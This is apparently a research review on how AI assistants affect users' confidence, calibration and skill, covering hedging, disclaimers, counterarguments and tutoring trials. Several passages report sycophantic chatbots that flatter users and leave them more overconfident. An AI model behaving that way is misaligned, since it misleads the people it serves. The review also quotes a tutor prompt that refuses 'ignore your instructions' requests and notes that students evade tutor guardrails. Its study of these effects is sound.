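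Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. A participant who is 73.5% confident is sensible to answer based on that belief, but her mistake is being too confident. People without AI also answered too often. In the third experiment, paid participants without AI got 33% of questions right and 46% wrong, losing about $1.30 per hundred questions. Those with AI lost about $6.40.

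The researchers made the advice wrong so that nobody could explain the drop in "I don't know" answers as sensible use of a reliable tool. But the participants did not know it was unreliable, and if the assistants they normally use are usually right, it was reasonable to trust this one. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiment cannot show whether people can tell good advice from bad, or how much accuracy they gain or lose from AI overall. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest of the six questions but often got the others right. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, so the problem also occurs when the AI is sometimes right.

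Film trivia also differs from a field someone is learning. People can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by thinking, but the clinic manager could find the flaw in her 91% figure with one calculation. The experiments show how readily people accept an answer they cannot check, and she may accept the assistant's assessment just as readily because she doesn't realise she can check it.

### Learning from a summary

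Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) studied what people take away from using AI to learn about a subject. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of their seven experiments. In the first, 1,104 people read about planting a vegetable garden using either ChatGPT or Google search, then had to advise a friend on planting one. In the second, 1,979 people received the same material, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, so any difference in results could not come from one tool finding better information. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries, using advice on healthy living.

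People who learned from summaries spent less time learning, put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person. This is some evidence of shallower learning, but people who know a lot can also write short advice to save effort, especially when they are paid the same however much they write.

In Melumad and Yun's studies, people who read AI summaries also reported learning fewer new things than people who searched, so they seem to have noticed that they had learned less. One might have expected the opposite, because the search experiments in the previous section found that looking things up makes people feel more knowledgeable, and a fluent AI summary might strengthen that effect. Without a knowledge test to compare with their self-reports, we can't tell whether they noticed the full difference.

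### Two explanations

Koch and *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) give different explanations of why someone might overrate herself after working with AI. Both papers are conceptual and report no experiments of their own.

As described in the first section, Koch suggests that people's opinion of themselves rises with their output while their understanding lags behind. He adds calibration as a fourth variable, alongside output, understanding and self-assessment, and expects it to get worse or fail to improve as a result. He expects less of an effect on people who have another source of information about their ability, such as real expertise or feedback from someone else.

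In the logic studies, people's estimates rose with their output, by almost the same amount as their scores. But they were estimating their assisted scores, and a person whose assisted score rises by 3.6 points should raise her estimate by about that much. Calibration also did not get worse in the second study. Koch's account allows for calibration merely stagnating, but that also makes the account harder to disprove.

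Kim and colleagues use the term "LLM fallacy" for when people treat work done with a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) as evidence of what they can do alone. They expect it when the task would normally take expertise, the result reads like an expert's, and the exchange is so smooth that nobody can say who contributed what. The clinic manager asked for a model, rejected two versions, suggested adding the weather and got a program that worked. She made real choices, so it is easy for her to feel that she built it. Kim and colleagues note that people can take too much credit whether or not the work is correct.

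The best evidence against this account is that the estimate of 11.6 did not change in the first logic study. This evidence is weak because people who paste a multiple-choice question into an AI have little doubt about who solved it, so the conditions that Kim and colleagues describe were largely absent. Melumad and Yun's finding that people felt less ownership of advice based on AI summaries also fits the account poorly. However, Kim and colleagues cite a study by Draxler and colleagues (2024) in which people did not feel that AI-written text was theirs but still declared themselves its authors.

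An experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers would randomly assign novices to do a small data analysis with or without an AI assistant. Before and after the analysis, the novices would predict their scores on a test they would then take alone. If Kim and colleagues are right, predictions will rise further above actual scores in the group with AI, and the gap will shrink if the screen marks which parts the AI produced. To test Koch's idea, researchers would give some people a more polished result but the same explanations. His account implies that these people will rate themselves more highly although they understand no more. If polish makes a difference but marking the AI's contribution doesn't, confusion about authorship is probably not the cause.

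Koch also predicts that merely fluent explanations will raise confidence, while explanations that show people where their own reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration. He cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which longer explanations made people trust AI answers more without helping them spot the wrong ones. In the follow-up study by Fernandes and colleagues, reading the AI's reasoning did not improve people's estimates, which is consistent with the first half of the prediction. The study did not test the second half, because the display never compared the AI's reasoning with the participant's own.

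### People who trust themselves too much to listen

Neither account is a reason to expect every user to be overconfident. In a trial of 704 people reported in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), every group underestimated its score on the final test, whether or not it had used AI.

Overconfident people may also use AI too little. Koch describes a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) of 249 people, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. Koch also cites Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally and did better with it.

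This seems to contradict what Marcoccia and colleagues found, but their participants knew that they didn't know the answers. Without AI, they were about 30% confident and had no opinion of their own to defend, whereas someone who believes she already understands a problem has a reason to reject advice.

The clinic manager could make both mistakes. On the first evening she knows no statistics, so she accepts the 91% as good news. Two weeks later she has a nine-page draft and believes she understands her method. If the assistant then tells her that predicting that every patient will attend would score 90%, she may decide that the assistant doesn't understand her clinic.

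## Experiments on warnings, expressed doubt and praise

Whether the clinic manager listens may depend on how the assistant words its objection. Researchers have tested many wordings, but nearly all of their experiments vary how sure the assistant sounds about its own answer, as in "I'm not sure this method works." There is very little evidence on how people respond to remarks about their own knowledge, such as "You may not know enough statistics to judge this."

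Doubt about the assistant's answers still matters in her case, because the assistant wrote the code and told her what the 91% meant. If she trusted those answers less, she might check them.

### Long explanations and honest wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments on longer explanations that Koch cites, and reported them in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to trivia questions or to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Most participants knew too little about the academic subjects to answer those questions on their own.

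A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can read but users normally don't see. These probabilities were fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on the measure that Fernandes and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful reached readers through the text.

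The researchers varied the explanations shown to the other 179 people. Each one opened by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was long, short or only that opening statement. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words long and its short ones 34. People trusted an answer more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with only the opening statement). Their trust did rise with the model's stated confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure".

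Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own probability, using only the ratings where the two happened to agree. In that subset, people's trust in the answers was closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and no participant used an assistant whose hedges were consistently reliable, so none had a chance to learn that the hedges were worth heeding.

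People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve even with matched wording. Across these experiments they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A novice who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right answer. The manager, though, has her own data and can run a check if someone tells her which one.

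Wording can also match a model's uncertainty only if the model is able to express that uncertainty accurately. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to do this in what they write.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of hedging by asking 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use any source they liked. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, four of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, the hedges were impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

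| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. They worked even though their placement was random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. They probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. People without AI searched for 93% of the questions and did best.

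Hedging looks more useful when it is tested on an AI that is wrong half the time, because almost anything that makes people trust such an AI less will help them. Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. On those figures, hedging at random stops improving overall accuracy once the AI is right about three quarters of the time. For impersonal hedges, which cut accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right, the break-even point is about 57%. Both points are rough because they rest on an exploratory analysis of eight questions. But today's assistants are right far more than three quarters of the time on most everyday questions, so indiscriminate hedging would probably lower their users' overall accuracy.

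The hedges barely changed people's confidence in their final answers, which averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale without hedges and 4.34 with first-person ones, although people in the first-person group were slightly less confident when the AI had hedged (4.26 against 4.42). The hedges did reduce people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91. A company that judges its assistant by how many people come back would therefore rate the hedging version lower, even though it was more useful.

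### Disclaimers and other remedies

In the medical study, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The manager has already made up her mind about her draft, which is closer to the design used by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the law school test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4o, good or bad at random, and could change their minds. A control group got plain advice, and the other participants got one of these versions:

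- A disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice reminded people to verify it, because the AI might not know their full situation.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The advice argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out the last step.

The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. Someone who follows 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad scores 1.5, while someone who can't tell good advice from bad scores 1. This measure is useful because general distrust doesn't improve it. If a person starts following half as much of both the good and the bad advice, their score stays the same.

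Only the disclaimer raised the score significantly, and only on the logic questions, where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. The highlighting and the unstated answer each helped people resist bad logic advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice, a drop that was not statistically significant. No version improved the score on the jars, where leaving out the final number made people more likely to ignore good advice altogether and highlighting made them less willing to adopt it fully.

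The disclaimer's success is surprising, since it was the same sentence every time and gave no clue about which advice was bad. The result may not hold up, because each person answered only two logic questions. None of the versions significantly changed people's final accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46% with advice. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after wrongly taking or rejecting advice than after choosing well.

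Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as hospital staff do with repeated false alarms. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. The manager has probably had a similar one at the bottom of her screen for two weeks.

People's own accounts suggest why such displays have uneven effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) asked participants in a study of medical questions why they had or hadn't checked the AI's answers. Many who saw no uncertainty information checked anyway because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, while others said they trusted it. Some who did see certainty values complained that they couldn't tell where the values came from. An assistant could avoid that complaint by giving the reason for its doubt. If it says, "I doubt the 91% means much, because nine in ten of your patients attend anyway,"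 the manager knows what to look at and can see for herself whether the objection is fair.

### Confidence that spreads to the user

An assistant's tone can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), *As Confidence Aligns*, in which people's confidence in their own decisions followed the confidence an AI expressed. People who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident when they no longer had it. Feedback during the task on whether they were right reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

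This result fits the small dip in self-confidence that Kim and colleagues found with hedged answers, and it is more worrying for someone in the manager's position. For two weeks an assistant has explained statistics to her in a confident tone, which was usually justified because most of her questions were basic. If that tone has made her more confident too, she is now surer of her judgement in general, including on the one point where she is wrong. A doubtful tone might lower her confidence in the same indirect way. But her confidence would then depend on the assistant's tone, which is no help on questions where the assistant has less information than she does, such as why her patients stay away.

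### Arguments for and against an answer

Assistants usually explain their answers, and they usually use the explanation to argue that the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people do better when they also read arguments against the answer.

Five groups of 25 people who had finished high school saw problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They could follow the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems, which is roughly the manager's position in statistics. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

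| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Arguments for it | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |

Arguments in favour made people accept more answers of both sorts. Arguments on both sides led them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. (The summary did the same, by smaller margins.)

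The benefit was largest for people who said they might be able to solve the problem given more time. With arguments on both sides, they judged 64% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for similar people who saw no explanation. Of the answers they accepted, 36% were wrong, compared with 51%. For people who said they couldn't solve the problem, arguments on both sides worked better than no explanation but slightly worse than the full reasoning. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation (80% correct) and worst with arguments on both sides (62%), perhaps because some of them gave up a correct view after reading a plausible objection.

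These results are tentative. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the overall gap between 54% and 60% is 13 judgements and could easily be chance. The subgroups are smaller still, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons. An earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), gives another reason for caution. People who read contrasting explanations were less confident in both their correct and their wrong judgements than people who read retrieved evidence, which is the same drawback a general warning has.

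Still, the approach suits the manager. She probably thinks she could work out whether her method is sound if she had the time. An assistant that gave the best case for and against her draft would have to mention the 90% attendance rate, but it wouldn't have to say anything about her.

### Explanations that people find helpful

After each problem, Palod's participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, both-sided arguments 72% and the full reasoning 57%. These ratings were poor indicators of whether an explanation helped them judge the answer correctly. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged only 56% correctly in the first case, compared with 67% in the second.

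That matters for studies that measure only how well people feel they understand, such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026). The study showed 128 people seven charts that specialists use to see what drives a prediction model, such as a ranking of the factors behind a credit score. Everyone saw every chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in either order. With the explanation, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used such tools gained the most.

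Truss and colleagues didn't test whether anyone understood the charts better. They say the explanations may have produced real understanding or only an illusion of it, and recommend that later studies add comprehension checks and error-detection tasks. Their statistical analysis links the rise in trust to the rise in felt understanding, but it would give the same result whether or not that understanding was real.

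The explanations also presented the system favorably. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end each one by describing how the system helps real users and to include any gains in accuracy from the original studies. Participants who saw a picture of a circuit board, for example, read that such images had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Learning this might well have made participants trust the prediction more, whether or not they could now interpret the picture.

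The manager's evenings with the assistant are more like this experiment than like a course with an exam. She reads a clear explanation of her own results, feels that she follows it and trusts the results more. She may have learned something, but the assistant can't know that just from her saying that it makes sense now.

### Agreement and praise

An assistant can also raise someone's confidence by taking their side. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users too much, and experiments on the effects of flattery appeared the same year.

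Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. Chatbots that disagreed made people less extreme and less certain. But people preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw only the ones that challenged them as biased.

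*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) looked at advice about personal conflicts. People who got flattering replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

These experiments show that agreement makes people surer of themselves. They can't show how far that confidence exceeded what the facts supported, because political arguments and quarrels seldom have a correct answer to check against. Neither team studied people asking for a verdict on technical work.

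The preference for agreement is a problem for an assistant that withholds endorsement. If the manager reacts as Rathje's participants did, she'll think the assistant is biased when it won't call her paper ready, and she can easily ask another one. People who consult several assistants may come to trust whichever one praised them.

### Telling people that they know less than they think

No published experiment seems to have tested the most direct warning, in which an assistant tells a user that she is less competent than she believes. The closest is a tutorial tested in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which Koch cites on overconfident people who reject good advice.

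Their 249 participants answered two sets of six logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four out of six. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. Between the sets, they answered four more questions, which served as a tutorial for half of them. When people in the tutorial group got a question wrong, they saw the right answer, why it was right and what was wrong with their own choice. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand and designed the tutorial to show people that they might be less capable than they believed.

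He and colleagues then looked at the 87 people who had taken the tutorial after misjudging their first score. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 questions out of six on the first set and 1.14 on the second. The 50 people who had overestimated themselves also seemed to use the AI's advice better. When they initially disagreed with it, their final answer was right 41% of the time, up from 27%. But among the 37 who had underestimated themselves, accuracy over the whole set fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought, came to see themselves as superior to the AI and stopped listening to it.

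Regression to the mean, which complicates the Dunning-Kruger research, could also explain these changes. On a new set of questions, both groups' scores should move back towards the average of about 57%, with or without a tutorial. The underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, and the overestimators' rose from 46% to 51%. Errors in self-estimates should shrink for the same reason in a group chosen for having made them. It is fairer to compare everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and He and colleagues found no significant difference between them on the second set in accuracy or in use of the advice.

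So even the closest experiment gives little reason to think that correcting people's view of themselves improves their work, and the possible harm to people who were too modest remains a concern. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of hearing about one's own limits, because the tutorial taught some logic, as Kruger and Dunning's training packet did. Telling the manager only that beginners overrate themselves would teach her no statistics. If she believed it, she would have a lower opinion of herself, but the flaw would still be in her nine pages.

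## Trials of hints, self-explanation and feedback on use

The assistant could change how it helps the clinic manager instead of commenting on her. It could hold back the full answer, ask her to explain what she has understood or show her how much of the work it has done. Researchers have tried each of these on people learning something new. Most participants practised mathematics or logic problems with known answers, which are much easier to mark than a nine-page draft.

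### A tutor that held back the solution

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems, then sat a closed-book exam without computers. Every exam problem closely matched one they had practised, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

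Each class practised in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with instructions to tutor the student and do as the student asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had much longer instructions.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both sets of instructions. GPT Tutor had to ask students to show their work so far and say where they were stuck before it gave any help. It then had to reveal as little as possible, at most the next step, and never the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions. When a student proposed an answer, it said whether the answer was right. If the student had reached the right answer without help, it also asked for an explanation.

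Teachers at the school supplied one or more correct solutions to every problem, along with common mistakes and how to respond to them. One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps that lead to it. They told GPT-4 to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to watch for students who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

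The table gives average scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the average for students with books plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used books, while GPT Tutor made no significant difference. The margin of error for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from a loss of about three marks to a gain of about two, so it probably did little harm, but there is no sign that it taught students more than books did.

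Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm from GPT Base. It may have misled students, because it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Or students may have copied its answers without thinking. The evidence favours copying. When GPT Base tended to make reasoning errors on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice marks about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

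A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but students would still copy its answers. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions and had correct ones to work from, so the trial does not show exactly how much each difference contributed.

Students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. GPT Tutor protected students' skills, but those who used it thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, and they hadn't. High-achieving students were over-optimistic too, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

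### Other evidence that full answers cost skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among programmers. Those who used AI while learning a new code library later did worse without help than those who had learned it without AI.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles in which people could ask for AI help only in the second phase. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the third phase, when it was no longer available. This is weaker evidence than Bastani's because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, although the researchers measured everyone's skill at the start.

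*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found that having AI available made no difference to learning on average. People who had the AI produce solutions tended to understand less, while those who asked it for explanations tended to understand more. These are only associations, but they suggest that the effect depends on how people use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly concludes from the controlled experiments that AI can improve the work people do with it while their unaided skill stays flat or falls, and that a lot depends on how the interaction is designed.

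### Four versions of one assistant

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared several designs directly. Their 85 participants, students and recent graduates of European universities, each used one of four versions of an assistant, all running on the same model:

- The standard version gave a full answer straight away, as ChatGPT usually does.
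- The self-explanation version ended its explanations by asking people to say what they had understood, and then corrected their misunderstandings.
- The counterargument version raised objections and likely misconceptions, followed by questions that people could skip.
- The guided-hints version steered people towards the next step and gave the full solution only if they pressed a button for it.

Participants spent six to eight minutes learning an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a harder task, a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers out of 3 for the concept and out of 4 for the puzzle.

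People with the standard version did worst on both tasks, averaging 1.90 out of 3 and 1.40 out of 4. The next table shows how much better the other groups did, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Compared with the standard version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 0.74 | 0.70 |
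| Counterarguments | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Guided hints | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Only the effect of guided hints on the puzzle was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the concept task, the four versions did not differ significantly overall. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and could have exaggerated the one it found.

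People using the hints version almost never pressed the buttons for a hint or a solution. They sent more messages than people with the standard version and worked through the puzzle in conversation.

Eleftheriou and colleagues also argue that self-explanation gave people the most accurate view of their own understanding. On the concept task, people with the standard version rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 and scored 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain rated theirs at 4.32, the lowest rating of any group, and scored 2.36.

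These ratings and grades are on different scales. If a rating of 1 meant no marks and a rating of 5 meant full marks, the standard group would have rated itself at 91% and scored 63%, while the self-explanation group would have rated itself at 83% and scored 79%. But a person can reasonably rate her understanding a 5 without expecting full marks. Even if we accept this conversion, the gap shrank mainly because grades rose (by about 15 points) and less because ratings fell (by about 8 points). Rozenblit and Keil's participants also lowered their ratings after explaining, but here the assistant also corrected people's explanations, which gave them a chance to learn.

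Besides its different teaching style, the standard version gave longer answers and lacked the buttons that let other participants turn a reply into a summary or a quiz. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from shorter replies. The researchers also recruited some participants through people they knew, and those participants may have tried harder or given kinder ratings.

### Showing people their own habits

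The designs described so far change what the assistant gives. *Designing Against Deskilling*, by Sebastian Maier, Kai Schwabe and colleagues, reports a trial that left the answers available and tried to change what people ask for. In August 2026, 704 adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems, seeing the correct solution after each one, and then took a six-question test without AI.

One group practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that gave only guidance at first but supplied the complete answer as soon as anyone asked for it. The researchers call such a request "answer offloading", because the person skips the work that builds the skill. One of the four groups had only the assistant, one also got feedback on how they used it, one also got a reward for needing less help, and one got both the feedback and the reward.

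The feedback was a short note that a language model wrote after each problem, based on the person's chat record. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for the practice they got, and pointed to something about their own understanding that they might consider. A bar beneath it ran from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes contained no advice, praise or blame, and never mentioned whether an answer was right. The researchers wanted people to decide for themselves, and worried that anyone who felt told to use the AI less would just obey.

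The reward was points, with no money attached. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no help or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for part of the calculation and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

| Group | Problems where people asked for the complete answer | Unaided test score | Overestimation (questions out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | −0.93 |
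| AI only | 18% | 62% | −0.53 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | −0.60 |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% | −0.68 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | −0.55 |

Maier and colleagues report that feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People who got feedback scored about five percentage points higher on the test, or a third of a question out of six.

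The evidence for this gain is thin. Both results were significant on the tests the researchers had registered in advance, which looked only for effects in the predicted direction, but both would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test. A simpler check, using each person's average, gave clearer support for the drop in offloading but not for the rise in test scores. People who read a note about their AI use after every problem may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, even if the note was worded neutrally.

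Feedback made people less likely to keep asking for complete answers, but it had little effect on whether they asked for one at all. About 38% of those who got feedback alone asked for at least one complete answer, compared with 39% of those who had the assistant alone. After asking for a complete answer, people asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it.

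The reward had no significant effect on offloading or test scores. It made people use the assistant less, but they seem to have given up useful guidance along with complete answers, and they reported more mental effort than people who got feedback. A penalty for needing help may discourage people from asking for help that teaches them something.

### People who underrated themselves

Every group in this trial underestimated its score on the final test, by between half a question and almost one question out of six. Participants had no instructions to estimate modestly, and the groups with AI had just watched an assistant make the problems look easy.

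Fernandes's logic studies found the opposite. Most British adults studied fractions at school and may remember disliking them. Participants in this trial had also just seen ten correct solutions, so they knew how often they had been wrong. An assistant that opened by warning these people about overconfidence would have been wrong about the average person in every group.

A reminder of their limits would have been especially unsuitable for the people who relied on AI most. People who felt less able to do fractions without AI asked for complete answers more often, and they may have needed encouragement to try a step themselves more than a reminder.

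People changed how they worked after feedback, but it made no measurable difference to how accurately they predicted their scores or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The test had only six questions, so it could have missed a small improvement. Similarly, in the Turkish trial, GPT Tutor prevented the loss of skill even though students misjudged its effect on them. An assistant may therefore be able to help a novice work better without first correcting her opinion of her own ability.

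### Refusing, hinting and reporting back

None of these trials compared refusal, hints on request and feedback on use with one another. The closest comparison is how each group did against people who had no AI.

By that standard, refusing to give solutions was enough to prevent the loss in Turkey. In the fractions trial, people whose assistant offered hints first and answers on request scored 62%, against 65% for those without AI, not a significant difference. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for answers made people think twice. Fewer than 40% of participants with the assistant alone ever requested a complete answer, whereas most practice conversations with GPT Base included a request for one. The comparison is loose, because British adults revising fractions for a survey have different reasons to ask for answers than teenagers whose practice marks count. But if the suggestion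 is right, an assistant could protect learning by explaining the method before it offers a complete answer, without refusing anything.

Adding feedback brought scores to 67%, about the same as for people who had no AI. So neither remedy made people clearly more skilled than ordinary practice would have.

AI help can do better than that when the alternative is no help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by about 2% with none, and the gains from ChatGPT's hints and the tutors' hints did not differ significantly. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a later trial that used AI to help choose what students practised next. In a five-month programming course at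 ten high schools in Taipei, an algorithm set each student's next problem partly from their exchanges with an AI tutor. Students taught this way scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence.

GPT Tutor and Maier's assistant both told people plainly whether a proposed answer was right, but didn't tell them how to work it out. An assistant that followed their example would give the clinic manager a verdict when she asks whether her draft is ready, instead of only asking her another question. It would tell her that her 91% doesn't show what she thinks it shows, and might then leave her to work out why by scoring the rule that predicts perfect attendance.

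Those assistants could judge answers reliably because they had been given the correct ones. GPT Tutor had teachers' solutions, and Maier's assistant had a verified solution to every fraction problem. The manager's draft has no answer key. An assistant can be sure about the attendance rule, which takes one line of arithmetic, but much less sure whether her method would work at another clinic. The quality of hints also depends on the tutor's understanding. A post by No More Marking, an assessment company, discusses a study in which an AI tutor made errors in only 0.14% of its messages, but an unpublished statistical method may have flaws that no list of common mistakes covers.

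### Frustration and leaving

In Turkey, students couldn't go elsewhere for an answer, because their laptops opened directly onto the tutor and a teacher and a staff member watched the room to make sure nobody used another website. Outside a classroom, someone who wants an answer but gets a hint can paste the question into a different assistant within seconds.

Maier and colleagues cite two studies on the effects of such restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that students may get round a tutor's guardrails when unrestricted help is available. Myung and colleagues (2026) studied an AI writing assistant in school English classes and found that withholding direct answers, which is supposed to help novices, can discourage weaker learners and make them depend on the system more.

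Students may also take part less. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* describes a chemistry course in which some students discussed questions with a chatbot as well as with a classmate. The results were promising, but participation was significantly lower with the chatbot. The paper also notes that there is little evidence on how students would treat a tutor that asks them questions in ordinary use.

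People in Eleftheriou's experiment did not seem to mind the extra work. The four versions didn't differ significantly in reported workload, trust or user experience, though with groups of 21, only large differences would be detectable. People using the counterargument version skipped most of the questions it offered, which may be why they weren't frustrated. At least two people using the self-explanation version did not realise that "Explain what you understood from my response" was a request to them. Eleftheriou and colleagues expect many students, even those who liked the new assistant, to stay with the ones they already use. They also worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable.

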